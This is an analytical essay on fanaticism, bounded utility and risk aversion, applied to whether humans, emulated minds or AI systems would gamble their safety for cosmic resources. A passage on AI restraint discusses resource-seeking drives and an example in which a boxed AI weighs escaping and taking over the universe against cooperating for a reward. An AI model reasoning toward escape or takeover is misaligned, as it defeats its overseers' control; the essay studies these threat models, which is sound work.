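Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine someone on their deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and continues with trades that each multiply the prize by ten and the probability by 0.999.

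Each trade looks excellent, but after 10,000 of them the ticket has only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of working, and after the 50,000 in Beckstead and Thomas's story the chance is below 1 in 10²¹. The person has given up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

They must accept this result, refuse one of the trades, or give up transitivity by holding that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first.

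The problem does not depend on these numbers. Suppose some larger prize can always make up for a small enough drop in probability. A finite series of small drops leads from certainty to any probability above zero, and with a large enough increase in the prize each time, every step is an improvement. By transitivity, the final gamble is better than the original sure thing, however small its chance of winning. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. To avoid it and keep transitivity, one must accept that at some point no prize, however large, can make up for a tiny drop in probability. They call this timidity, and for an expected utility maximiser it amounts to bounded utility.

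The table shows how far four agents would go with the devil.

| Utility of t more years | Bounded above? | Trades accepted | Final ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | No | all | depends on when the devil stops |
| ln(1 + t) | No | about 1,000 | about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, 37% chance |
| 1 − (1 + t)^(−0.1) | Yes | 24 | 10²⁴ years, 97.6% chance |
| 1 − e^(−0.01t) | Yes | 3 | 1,000 years, 99.7% chance |

The logarithmic agent stops trading only because the prizes grow too slowly. With a ticket for 10¹⁰⁰⁰ years, it would refuse to trade for 10¹⁰⁰¹ years but accept 10¹⁰⁰², so a devil who offered larger prizes could keep it trading. The agent in the last row refuses the fourth trade whatever the prize, and the agent in the third row likewise refuses all further trades once it holds a ticket for 10³⁰ years.

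An agent can also stop trading by ignoring very small probabilities. If it values years linearly but treats any chance below 1 in 100,000 as zero, it takes all of the first 10,000 trades and about 1,500 more. This rule also makes tiny differences in probability near the threshold decisive. In Beckstead and Thomas's example, an agent prefers one extra life to 10⁸⁰ extra lives because the chance of the first is just above the threshold and the chance of the second is just below it.

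### The costs of refusing

Beckstead and Thomas show that refusing a trade because the prize is already enormous, which may seem reasonable, reflects an attitude that has stranger results elsewhere. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. An improved version saves 10,000 in 99% of the cases where it pays out, and 999 in the rest. The next version saves 100,000 or 998, with the same odds. Each change multiplies the likely prize by ten and reduces the unlikely one by a single life. After 1,000 changes, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. An agent whose utility levels off early enough must hold that at least one of the changes was not an improvement.

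Another example is a coin flip that gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. If an agent's utility for 10¹⁰ happy years is close enough to its upper bound, the agent would refuse one more second of misery on tails in exchange for raising the prize to 10⁸⁰ years.

A ceiling on utility can also make a choice depend on people whom nobody can affect. Take an agent that values a total of N billion happy lives at N/(N + 10). If nobody else exists, it would rather create a billion happy people for certain than take a 5% chance of creating 100 billion. If a trillion happy people already live in a distant galaxy, it prefers the gamble. People likewise tend to take larger risks with money as they get wealthier, and few find that troubling. It seems much odder for a decision about how to help people on Earth to depend on how many people live in other galaxies.

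CARA agents avoid this oddity if the distant population is known, or if it varies independently of the gamble. Russell's *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) uses the function −2^(−n), where n is the number of happy lives. A known distant population of m multiplies every expected utility by 2^(−m), which leaves the ranking unchanged. But if each unhappy life counts as −1, the function has no lower limit, and the agent is fanatical about losses, though not about gains. With these units, it would accept ten unhappy lives for certain to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of thirty.

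Some agents with bounded utility even favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians cannot rule out an unlikely conspiracy to hide a terrible past. If history was good, the world's value is already near the upper bound, and further benefits add almost nothing. The utopians might therefore reject a policy that helps everyone alive if history was good, and choose one that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true.

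Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, concludes from problems like these that fanaticism is the more plausible view.

### The costs of accepting

Fanatics, however, must face gambles like Menger's, which are worth more than any sure sum. Beckstead and Thomas show that this does not depend on expected utility theory. For a fanatic, given any good outcome, there is a second so good that a one-half chance of it is better than the first for certain, a third so good that a one-quarter chance of it is better than the second for certain, and so on. A gamble that offers the second with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/4, and so on, is then better than every outcome it could produce.

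Suppose a fanatic owns tickets to two independent gambles of this kind. Whatever the first ticket pays, the fanatic will want to trade the winnings for the unplayed second ticket. The fanatic knows this in advance but has no reason to prefer the second ticket now.

This is awkward for one of Wilkinson's own arguments, which Russell examines. Someone who rejects fanaticism has to choose between a safe option and a risky one without knowing how much good happened in the ancient Indus Valley. Wilkinson shows that, under certain assumptions, the risky option can be better given this uncertainty even though it would not be better given any particular amount of good. The person would then judge the risky option better today while knowing that years of archaeology would lead them to conclude that it is not, whatever the findings.

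That does look irrational. But Russell proves that fanatics must sometimes do it too, as the example of the two tickets suggests, so the argument cannot support fanaticism. An expected utility maximiser with bounded utility never does it. It avoids the Indus Valley problem either by letting a known number of distant lives affect its choices or by putting separate ceilings on near and distant value.

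Russell also weakens the objection about distant galaxies. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every level of value, it gives at least as good a chance of reaching that level, and for some level a better chance. Hardly anyone rejects the rule that a dominating gamble is better. Gamble W creates 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n. Two other gambles, X and Y, depend on the same tosses and one bonus coin.

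| First head on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| X if the bonus coin lands heads, Y if tails | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y if the bonus coin lands heads, X if tails | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| X and Y together | 4 | 8 | 16 |

X and Y each have a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven, and so on. W therefore dominates both. If distant lives never affected which local gamble was better, W here and another W far away would be better than X here and Y far away. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, so the two combinations are equally good.

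Anyone who counts only the total number of happy lives must therefore either let distant lives affect some choices or reject stochastic dominance. A narrower principle, which covers only gambles with finitely many outcomes, avoids the contradiction and is enough for Beckstead and Thomas's objection. Russell suspects that any good reason to believe the narrow principle would also support the broad one.

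Fanatics also become preoccupied with infinity. If a tiny chance of a large enough finite good is better than any sure thing, the same chance of an infinite good must be better still. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilisation that is almost certain infinite value is impossible. If its members were fanatics, they would probably spend nearly everything looking for it instead of building a utopia.

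### Leaving some gambles unranked

Christian Tarsney's *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) offers a third approach. As Russell describes it, Tarsney holds that stochastic dominance is the only requirement of rational choice under risk. Neither a long shot at an enormous prize nor a sure good dominates the other, so a person may choose either. Refusing the long shot would then be reasonable even without a ceiling on utility, but one person's refusal would not predict much about what another reasonable person would choose.

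Dominance rules out more choices when people face other risks. Compare a sure $1 with an even chance of $3 or nothing. Neither dominates, because the sure dollar gives a better chance of getting at least $1 and the gamble gives a better chance of getting at least $3. Suppose the person also faces an unrelated risk in which gaining k dollars and losing k dollars each have a probability proportional to 0.9ᵏ. For any given amount, their total is now at least as likely to reach it with the gamble as with the sure dollar, so dominance requires them to take the gamble.

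An expected utility maximiser whose utility has both an upper and a lower limit would have to take it too. Hansson's agent, from the earlier sections, seems to be an exception because it is indifferent between these two options however much money it has. But its utility has no lower limit, and the background risk makes its expected utility minus infinity whichever option it picks.

### One bet or a hundred

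In 1963 Paul Samuelson described a colleague who turned down a coin flip that would win $200 or lose $100, but said he would accept a hundred such flips. The colleague's attitude is easy to understand, because a hundred flips gain $5,000 on average and lose money only about one time in 2,300.

Samuelson proved that refusing one flip but accepting a series of them can be inconsistent for an expected utility maximiser. If it would refuse one flip at every level of wealth the series could lead to, it must also refuse the whole series, however long.

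To see why, let w be the agent's starting wealth and Sₖ its total winnings after k independent flips. Just before the last flip, the agent has w + Sₙ₋₁. Whatever that amount is, it would rather stop than flip again. Averaging over all the ways the earlier flips could have gone gives

E[u(w + Sₙ)] < E[u(w + Sₙ₋₁)].

So n flips are worse than n − 1. By the same reasoning, n − 1 flips are worse than n − 2, and so on down to none:

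E[u(w + Sₙ)] < E[u(w + Sₙ₋₁)] < … < E[u(w + S₁)] < u(w).

The proof applies to a hundred flips only if the colleague would refuse a single flip at every level of wealth he might reach, from $9,900 below his starting point to $19,800 above it. If he would accept one flip when he was a few thousand dollars richer, the proof fails and his answers may be consistent. If he would refuse throughout the range, he has to change one of his answers, but the theorem doesn't determine which. Samuelson thought the colleague's mistake was accepting the hundred flips, though many philosophers since have thought it was refusing the single flip.

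### Which agents repetition changes

Zhao defends the second view in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*. People face many risky decisions in a lifetime, and nearly everyone would prefer a policy of always choosing the option with the higher average payoff to one of always playing safe. Zhao concludes that they should follow that policy in each decision, even if they would have played safe if it were the only decision they faced.

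The mathematics behind this requires independent gambles with positive average payoffs, none of them far larger than the rest. As their number n grows, the expected total grows in proportion to n but its spread only in proportion to √n, and the probability of a large overall loss shrinks roughly exponentially. An agent will therefore accept a long enough series unless its utility falls at least exponentially as losses grow. Zhao states the condition for acceptance as u(x)·e^(ax) tending to zero, for every positive a, as x goes to minus infinity.

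CARA utility fails this condition. Because the flips are independent,

E[e^(−αSₙ)] = (E[e^(−αX)])ⁿ,

where X is the result of one flip. The agent refuses one flip if the expression in brackets is greater than 1, and raising a number greater than 1 to the nth power only makes it larger. A CARA agent with α = 0.005 refuses Samuelson's flip and would pay about $165 to avoid a hundred of them. Its dread of the worst results grows as fast as their probability shrinks.

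In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson compares two donations. One is certain to cure one person of blindness, and the other has a 1 in 100 chance of curing 101 people. The table shows how many times an agent would have to face this choice before it preferred always taking the gamble. The first two figures are Wilkinson's.

| Utility of curing v people | Bounded above? | Repetitions needed |
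|---|---|---|
| √v | No | about 2,540 |
| ln(v + 1) | No | about 5,060 |
| −1/(v + 1) | Yes | about 10,100 |
| 1 − e^(−αv) | Yes | never, if it refuses once |

The agent in the third row has a ceiling and still comes round to the gamble. So the long-run argument does not separate bounded utility from unbounded utility. It puts pressure on agents whose caution fades as their total grows, and an agent can give in to that pressure over thousands of small choices without losing its ceiling. (Wilkinson states that repetition eventually changes every agent whose absolute risk aversion strictly rises or falls with wealth. This is too broad. An agent with utility −e^(−x) − e^(−2x) becomes less cautious as it gets richer, but it refuses an even chance of gaining 1.1 or losing 1 however often the bet is repeated.)

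Thoma (2019), in *Risk aversion and the long run*, makes a similar argument against Buchak's version of rank-dependent utility. Thoma argues that if agents judge whole courses of action, the theory's recommendations approximately match those of expected utility theory. But the convergence can be very slow. With linear utility and the weighting function p², an agent switches to the riskier donation only after about 320,000 repetitions. Wilkinson puts the figure at 11, but 11 repetitions of the gamble are worth only about 1.1 cures to this agent, compared with 11 cures for certain.

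Even an agent that prefers the riskier policy may not be able to follow it. Near the end of its life it has few decisions left, so playing safe looks better again. If it expects this, it may have reason to play safe now. The philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson describes this as a game between a person's earlier and later selves, in which each does best to refuse its own gamble, although they would all prefer that every self accept. Zhao answers that an agent should choose the best plan at the start and stick to it.

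### Many copies and single decisions

The same reasoning applies to many agents who choose at once. In one of Zhao's examples, a disease has infected 1,000 people. One response has an even chance of saving all of them, and the other saves 400 for certain. If 100 cities faced this choice and all took the risk, there would be only about a 2% chance that they saved fewer people in total than if all had played safe. Zhao argues that each city's officials should follow the rule that would be best if everyone followed it. The argument seems even stronger for exact copies of one agent, since each could expect the rest to reason and choose as it did.

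But having many copies does not help if their gambles all depend on the same event. A hundred copies who share the result of one of Samuelson's flips have an even chance of winning $20,000 or losing $10,000 between them, which is a bigger version of the bet each refused. The copies must also care about their combined total. If each cares only about its own winnings, the others' wins do not compensate it for a loss. And CARA agents who care about the total still refuse together any gambles they would each refuse alone.

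The long-run argument is also weakest for the largest gambles. Zhao excludes series in which one decision outweighs the rest. Wilkinson points out that a moderately risk-averse agent will still choose the safe option when the stakes are high enough, however many ordinary gambles it expects to face. Wilkinson gives the example of deciding whether to start a war. A gamble on the whole human future would be an extreme case, because losing it could rule out any later gambles.

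### Incoherent, unattractive or neither

Bounded utility is coherent. An agent that maximises the expected value of a utility function with upper and lower limits ranks every gamble consistently, including those with infinitely many prizes. It respects stochastic dominance and never prefers an option that it knows it would reject whatever it learned. Fanatics cannot do both. If coherence is the test of reflection, bounded utility meets it more easily than unbounded utility does.

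The best reply concerns uncertainty about what matters. Suppose an agent thinks its utility should probably be bounded but gives some credence to a theory on which value has no limit. Suppose also that the agent and each theory maximise expected utility, and that the agent shares any preference on which all the theories agree. Beckstead and Thomas use a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi to show that the agent's utility function must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. Adding even a small multiple of an unbounded function to a bounded one makes the result unbounded. For example, the CARA agent with α = 0.000001 prefers a sure $1 million to a coin flip for any prize, however large. If each dollar also added a trillionth of a unit of utility, the agent would prefer the flip for any prize above about $264 billion.

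Defenders of a ceiling on utility can reject this way of handling uncertainty. Beckstead and Thomas mention the alternative of acting on the theory one finds most plausible. They also accept that the result could count against using expected utility theory for such questions. A defender can add that many preferences are not theories about value, so someone who has little use for a second $50 million need not wonder whether they ought to want it more.

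I see little wrong with a ceiling on the value of a person's own wealth or lifespan. It makes their choices depend on how much they already have, as most people's choices do, and the strangest examples arise only very close to the limit. A ceiling on the value of other people's lives is much harder to defend, because it means that saving a million people could matter less if enough others were already doing well. Defenders can answer that fanaticism and the rule of ignoring small probabilities have consequences at least as strange, but this only shows that the alternatives are also bad.

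Reflection would affect some refusals more than others. A person who turned down a small favourable bet without noticing that hundreds more would follow has a good reason to reconsider. But taking a sure $1 million over a coin flip for $50 million is not inconsistent if the million would already give the person most of what they want from money.

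## Whether human-derived agents would risk their safety for cosmic resources

Whether an agent with human values would risk its safety for a chance to gain other stars and galaxies depends on whether it wants them for itself or for others. It also depends on factors that rarely arise in choices about money, such as whether the agent will die soon anyway and whether rivals are already expanding.

### From risk aversion to restraint

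Researchers first applied the argument for restraint to AI systems rather than people. In 2008 Steve Omohundro observed that AIs with very different goals would all find it useful to acquire resources, which suggests that a powerful AI might seize them. Shulman (2010) replied in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that the danger is smaller when the AI cannot be confident of winning. Such an AI is less likely to succeed and has less reason to try, because it could lose whatever it would gain by cooperating.

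Salamon illustrated this in a talk that she described as joint work with Shulman, and mostly his. In her example, if an AI confined to a box tries to escape, it has an 80% chance of taking over the universe and a 20% chance of being caught and shut down by its makers. It can instead cooperate in return for a modest reward. If shutdown has a utility of 0 and taking over the universe has a utility of 1, the AI cooperates when a guaranteed reward has a utility above 0.8. A ceiling on utility therefore helps only if a modest reward brings the AI most of the way to that ceiling.

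Another of Salamon's examples shows how low the limit on useful resources must be for an agent to prefer a small, certain share to a gamble. An AI wants copies of a particular genome, up to some maximum number, and can have a trillionth of the universe for certain or a 10% chance of all of it. It takes the certain share unless its maximum is more than ten times what a trillionth of the universe can hold. An AI that could use up to a billionth of the universe would therefore gamble, even though its utility is bounded and it has no use for 99.9999999% of the prize.

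In the conference abstract *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*, Shulman makes the broader claim that most utility functions lead to risk aversion over resources, "save for a narrow class of exceptions". Salamon's evidence that people have risk-averse preferences is Posner's informal question about a googol years.

Nick Bostrom writes in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a person will typically not bet all her capital on an even chance of doubling it, and a state will typically not risk all its territory for a 10% chance of a tenfold expansion. He attributes this to diminishing returns from resources, which might not apply to an AI. KatjaGrace (2014) summarises his conclusion in *Superintelligence 7*, a reading guide to the relevant chapter, as being that a superintelligence that could take over the world would be more likely to do so than a human group with the same power.

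Both of Bostrom's gambles leave expected holdings unchanged. Any risk-averse agent would refuse them, including one with an unbounded utility function such as the logarithm or square root, so refusing them is not evidence that utility is bounded. A better test would be to offer a state a 10% chance of multiplying its territory by a million, but no state has ever had that option.

The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use it to conquer the world. A commenter on KatjaGrace's guide thought it would probably have refused even a gamble with a 50% chance of global dominance and a 50% chance of destruction. Another doubted that a few atomic bombs could have defeated the Soviet Union, in which case the odds alone explain the restraint. Bostrom lists other reasons why human groups hold back, including moral rules, confusion about what would follow, and the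 difficulty of trusting fellow conspirators. For example, if a hundred people could seize power, sixty of them could then exclude the other forty, and a smaller group could exclude others in turn.

Some of these restraints would be weaker for emulated minds. Copies of one person might trust each other far more than a hundred generals would, and minds that ran faster might better predict how a takeover would end. Emulated minds could therefore be bolder than the person they were copied from, even with the same utility function.

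### How much risk of death a prize can justify

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth from AI. Jones starts by valuing the life of a 40-year-old who might live another 40 years at $10 million, or about $250,000 a year. This is roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

The same approach works for a single gamble between death and greater wealth. Let death have a utility of 0 and the agent's present life a utility of 6, and let c be the agent's consumption as a multiple of what it is now. Then

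- with γ = 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c
- with logarithmic utility, u(c) = 6 + ln c.

The agent accepts a risk of death d if (1 − d)·u(c) is greater than 6, which means that

d < 1 − 6/u(c).

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption raises utility only to 7, so no prize justifies a risk above 1/7, or about 14%. The table gives the highest risk that each of four agents would accept.

| Utility function | Consumption doubles | Tenfold gain | Gain of 10²⁰ | Any gain |
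|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (γ = 1) | 10% | 28% | 88% | no limit below 100% |
| CRRA, γ = 1.1 | 10% | 26% | 62% | 62.5% |
| CRRA, γ = 2 | 8% | 13% | 14% | 14% |
| CRRA, γ = 3 | 6% | 8% | 8% | 8% |

If γ exceeds 1, the agent's utility has a ceiling, and the highest risk of death it would accept for cosmic resources is 1/[1 + 6(γ − 1)]. The reassuring figure of 14% assumes γ = 2, but the acceptable risk rises to 62% at γ = 1.1 and 94% at γ = 1.01. It changes fastest when γ is close to 1, where many of the estimates from game shows and household saving lie.

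Even that agent would accept a 10% risk of immediate death to more than triple its consumption. Many people would surely refuse. These people either value their lives at more than six times their consumption or dread death in a way that the model leaves out.

### Jones's results

In Jones's first model, AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of extinction for each year that society uses it. Society should continue until the risk multiplied by the value of life reaches the growth rate. This happens when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption, up from six at the start. Under logarithmic utility, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the accumulated risk of extinction is about one in three. With γ = 2, the value of life rises much faster with consumption, so society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the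 accumulated risk is 4%.

But unbounded utility doesn't always favour the gamble. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the expected loss in the first year is 2% × 6 = 12% of a year's consumption and the gain is only 10%, so even the logarithmic society never starts. It would accept a far larger risk for a large enough prize delivered all at once, but here the gains come in small steps, and each step has to be worth its own risk.

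Jones's second model has a one-time extinction risk at the start, followed by either faster growth or a "singularity" that immediately makes consumption infinite. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth accepting when AI does not change ordinary mortality.

| γ | Growth rises from 2% to 10% a year | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

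When γ is 1 or less, infinite consumption is worth any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that much of economics assumes a γ above 1.

With γ = 2, the figure of 7.1% is half the 14% from the single gamble because people in Jones's model will get richer even without AI. At 2% growth a year, they already expect to gain half of the discounted utility that infinite consumption could add, so they have less to gain from the gamble. A civilisation that already has good prospects should therefore accept less risk of losing them.

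The same holds for an agent that is already rich. With γ = 2, someone who consumes ten times as much as today's average American has a utility of 6.9 out of a possible 7, and would accept at most a 1.4% risk of death, however large the fortune on offer. At a hundred times the average, the limit is 0.14%. In the earlier choices between a sure million and a coin flip, wealth made this kind of agent bolder, because the million mattered less to it. Here wealth makes it more cautious, because it is risking its life, and a richer life is worth more to it. Wealth changes the logarithmic agent's choices much less, and at ten times average consumption it would still accept an 85% risk of death for a further 10²⁰-fold gain.

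Poverty makes agents more willing to take the risk. At a fifth of average consumption, the γ = 2 agent has a utility of only 2 and would accept a 71% risk. Jones similarly expects people in poor countries to be more willing to gamble on AI. If emulated workers could be copied cheaply and had to compete for the same jobs, many of them might live close to subsistence, and a ceiling on their utility would do little to keep them from gambling.

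*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), which uses a similar utility function, points out that one parameter in such models determines both how strongly people prefer steady consumption over time and how much extinction risk they accept, though it isn't obvious that the two attitudes go together. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is much worse, which would make them more cautious than the tables suggest.

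### Longer lives and larger populations

In Jones's model, the ceiling applies to utility from consumption within each year, while utility adds up across years of life and people. If AI also halves ordinary mortality, from 1% to 0.5% a year, the acceptable risk for infinite consumption rises from 7.1% to 30% with γ = 2, and from 2.6% to 27% with γ = 3. With a lower discount rate, both figures rise to about 91%. So an agent that gains little from a second galaxy's worth of goods may still accept a large risk for a longer life.

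In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it would then increase life expectancy as long as the risk that it would kill everyone was below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

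Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately, so he also considers risk-averse preferences over years of life, with γ = 0.26. If this value is applied directly to the number of years, an agent would refuse the coin flip unless winning multiplied its remaining life by more than about 2.5. But the same agent would accept up to a 93% risk of immediate death for the chance to live 1,400 more years instead of 40, so refusing to gamble on a doubling implies little about willingness to gamble for larger prizes.

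Discounting makes more difference. If an agent discounts future years at 3%, no lifespan is worth more than about 33 undiscounted years. Someone with a 2.5% annual risk of death would then accept a 44% risk of immediate death to reduce the annual risk to 1 in 1,400, and at most a 45% risk to live forever.

An emulated mind that doesn't age would already have most of the value of immortality. With the same discount rate and a life expectancy of 1,400 years, it would accept at most a 2.3% risk of immediate death to become immortal. This is perhaps the best reason to expect emulated minds to be more cautious than the people they came from. The argument depends on discounting, because an agent that valued every year equally would accept a 99.8% risk of immediate death to extend its life expectancy from 1,400 years to a million.

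When a gamble risks other people's lives, the odds worth accepting also depend on the descendants those people might have. Suppose an altruist values happy lives in proportion to their number and could stake the Earth's 8 billion people on a chance of creating 10²⁰. If the safe path preserved only those 8 billion lives, the altruist should accept a chance of success as low as about one in 12 billion. But their descendants might settle the galaxy anyway. If the safe path has a 30% chance of leading to the same 10²⁰ lives, the altruist should reject any gamble with a smaller chance of success.

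Jones similarly finds that, with γ above 1 and no change in mortality, the acceptable risk falls to zero as society's discount rate, which includes ordinary mortality, approaches zero. This is because an infinite future is at stake, and even infinite consumption adds only a finite amount of utility to each year of it. Someone with unbounded concern for future people can therefore be extremely protective of the present world. But the same concern leads them to gamble when they believe that safety would close off most of the future.

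### Agents with mixed values

People seldom want resources for only one purpose. An agent might care mostly about its own comfort, which takes a limited amount, and slightly about some aim that can always use more. Let x be the resources it controls, measured in comfortable lifetimes, and let

U(x) = (1 − e^(−x)) + x/1,000,000.

The first part never exceeds 1, while the second grows without limit but so slowly that in any ordinary choice the agent behaves almost exactly like one with bounded utility. It prefers a sure 10 lifetimes to an even chance of 1,000 or nothing, because the sure amount has a utility of almost exactly 1 and the gamble only 0.5005. It would keep the sure 10 lifetimes unless the gamble offered an even chance of about a million or more.

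The agent gambles when the prize exceeds a million lifetimes. To accept a one-in-ten chance of winning, it needs a prize of more than about 9 million lifetimes, and to accept a one-in-a-million chance, it needs more than about a trillion. The Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars. If each could support one comfortable lifetime, the agent would give up its guaranteed 10 lifetimes for about a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting the galaxy.

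The experiments and polls covered so far could not detect the second part of this agent's utility, but that part determines what the agent does about cosmic resources.

The size of the weight on the second part matters as much as whether that part exists. If the weight were a trillionth instead of a millionth, the galaxy would add only 0.1 to the agent's utility, and the agent would stake its 10 lifetimes only if the chance of winning were above 91%. For any prize of known size, a small enough weight keeps the agent from accepting long odds. But a trillionth is not small enough if the prize is a billion such galaxies, because the agent would then accept a one in 100 million chance of winning.

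As the agent with the original weight gets richer, its second aim affects its choices at smaller stakes. Beyond about 14 lifetimes, each additional one adds more to the second part of its utility than to the first. An agent with 1,000 lifetimes would stake 100 of them on a coin flip to win 101, but it would stake all 1,000 only if winning left it with more than about a million. It would take many risks with its surplus while keeping enough to live on, which is roughly how many rich people behave.

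Some people seem to have such open-ended aims. Bankman-Fried's answers about betting the Earth are an extreme example. But adding the parts together is only one way to model mixed values. Someone might treat the safety of their own world as a condition on everything else, and pursue large altruistic aims only where they don't threaten it.

### Emulated minds, successors and institutions

An accurate emulation of a person would start with that person's habits as well as their utility function. Whatever made the person refuse gambles, whether bounded utility or fear of regret, would probably restrain the emulation too at first.

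The emulation's circumstances would change what counts as a loss, though. Bostrom mentions mind uploading with regular backups as a route to far longer lifespans. An emulation with a safe backup might send a copy on an expedition with only a 10% chance of survival, and regard failure as the loss of a few memories. A human who took the same risk would probably die. Even if such an emulation took these risks repeatedly, its behavior would reveal very little about whether its utility was bounded.

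If a war could destroy every copy, including the backups, an emulation would risk its life by fighting, and its human caution would matter again. Some emulations might also regard each copy as a separate person with its own life to lose. Nobody knows how emulated people would feel about losing a copy, and their feelings could change as they got used to being copied.

Human descendants are harder to predict. They could inherit an interest in safety and comfort, but over many generations they might edit their desires or adopt a culture that prized expansion. Present-day choices are weak evidence of what people with different bodies, lifespans and ambitions would choose, even if each change seemed reasonable to those who made it.

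Institutions may not share the risk attitudes of the people they serve. *The Economics of p(doom)* considers the possibility that a few individuals with exceptionally low risk aversion will decide whether to deploy transformative AI. It therefore includes calculations with γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, at or below 1, which would make the decision-makers' utility unbounded even if most people's were bounded. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that risks of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

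Bostrom's method implies that a leader with 10 years left to live would accept a risk of death of over 99% for a chance at 1,400 more. A young population would have more to lose and more time to wait for a safer attempt. An institution can therefore be reckless on its members' behalf even when everyone involved is human and has ordinary preferences.

### Selection for expansive values

Even if nearly every human-derived agent declined the gamble, those that accepted might end up with most of the resources. For example, suppose there are 10,000 agents with one unit of resources each, and 100 want to expand while the rest are content. The 100 accept a gamble that kills nine in ten of them and multiplies the survivors' resources by a million. On average, 10 survive and hold a total of 10 million units, or 99.9% of all resources.

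Predicting what a typical agent would choose is therefore different from predicting who will control the galaxy. Bostrom's point about states is true of most states most of the time, but as another commenter on KatjaGrace's guide points out, a few hundred Spaniards under Cortés and Pizarro risked their lives to conquer empires and succeeded. Local allies and epidemics also helped them. Spain itself risked very little, which suggests that a cautious society can expand by letting its least cautious members go.

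Selection has less time to work if one gamble endangers everyone, but then only one agent has to accept the gamble. If 100 groups could each launch a dangerous technology, and each independently had a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would launch is about 87%. The cautious groups would be safe only if they could stop the launch.

Selection could also favour caution. Gamblers who kept betting everything, as in Cowen's game with Bankman-Fried, would eventually die out. The agents that did best in the long run might be those that risked only part of what they had, or that gambled once and then became careful. An agent's values spread most reliably when each failure destroys only one branch of its expansion.

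### Rivals who might expand first

The survival model assumed that an agent who declines the gamble is safe. Suppose instead that a rival may expand first and kill it, with probability h. The γ = 2 agent should then accept a risk d as long as

(1 − d)·u(c) > (1 − h)·6.

For an unlimited gain, the highest acceptable risk is 14% if there is no threat (h = 0), 31% if h is 20%, and 57% if h is 50%. Even an agent that had no use for extra resources would accept a risk just below h. An agent with bounded utility could therefore start a war for the galaxy purely out of fear, even if it would otherwise have been content with the resources it had.

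A rival may have the same fear. If two agents with low ceilings on their utility each expect the other to attack, each may think it safer to strike first, even if neither wants the other's territory. Such agents would gain a great deal from an agreement. Salamon notes that a risk-averse agent does much better by splitting the universe evenly than by flipping a coin for all of it. With γ = 2 and a large enough universe, half of it provides nearly the maximum utility of 7, while an even chance of getting everything or dying is worth only 3.5.

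The agreement has to be credible, as Salamon acknowledges. Suppose a bounded agent would get almost all it wants from either a kept agreement or a victory. If it thinks the other side is 60% likely to keep its word, but gives itself a 70% chance of winning a war, it will still fight. Smaller promises are easier to trust, especially when both sides can keep them quickly. The same reasoning lies behind proposals to pay risk-averse AIs to cooperate. An agent that wants as much as possible is harder to satisfy with a fixed share, though it too would prefer half for certain to a 49% chance of everything.

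### Exotic physics

The resources at stake may also exceed those of the known universe. Salamon considers an AI that can use vastly more copies of its favourite genome than the known universe has room for. If it gives a probability of 10⁻²⁰ to some undiscovered physics that would allow 10²⁰⁰ copies, the expected number is 10¹⁸⁰, which outweighs anything it could do with ordinary matter, so it will devote everything it has to looking for the new physics.

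An AI that wants to make a discovery may be cautious about gambling for ordinary resources, because a good laboratory might be nearly enough and a trillion times as much matter need not make the discovery a trillion times as likely. If it could either keep a trillionth of the universe for certain or take a 10% chance of all of it, it would gamble only if having the whole universe made success more than ten times as likely. An agent with enormous or even unlimited ambitions could therefore behave as though its utility levelled off quickly as its resources grew.

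The mixed agent described above would reason in the same way. At 10²⁰⁰ lifetimes, the expected contribution of exotic physics to the unbounded part of its utility is 10¹⁷⁴, which makes its own comfort irrelevant. Whether the agent would protect itself or risk its safety depends on the experiments. If they take a long time and require a stable civilisation, it has an overwhelming reason to protect itself. If the most promising experiment could destroy the planet, the agent would run it for even a slightly better chance of success. An agent whose utility was bounded at a few comfortable lifetimes would have no reason to do either.

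### When expansion is the safer choice

An agent that is reluctant to gamble for resources may still be willing to acquire them. An agent with γ = 2 gains a little utility from every increase in consumption, so it would accept another galaxy if it could do so safely and without giving anything up. Even an agent that cared about only one planet could use distant matter to build defences for it, or to keep backups where an accident at home couldn't reach them. As technology improved, sending out probes could take so few resources that even these small benefits would make it worthwhile.

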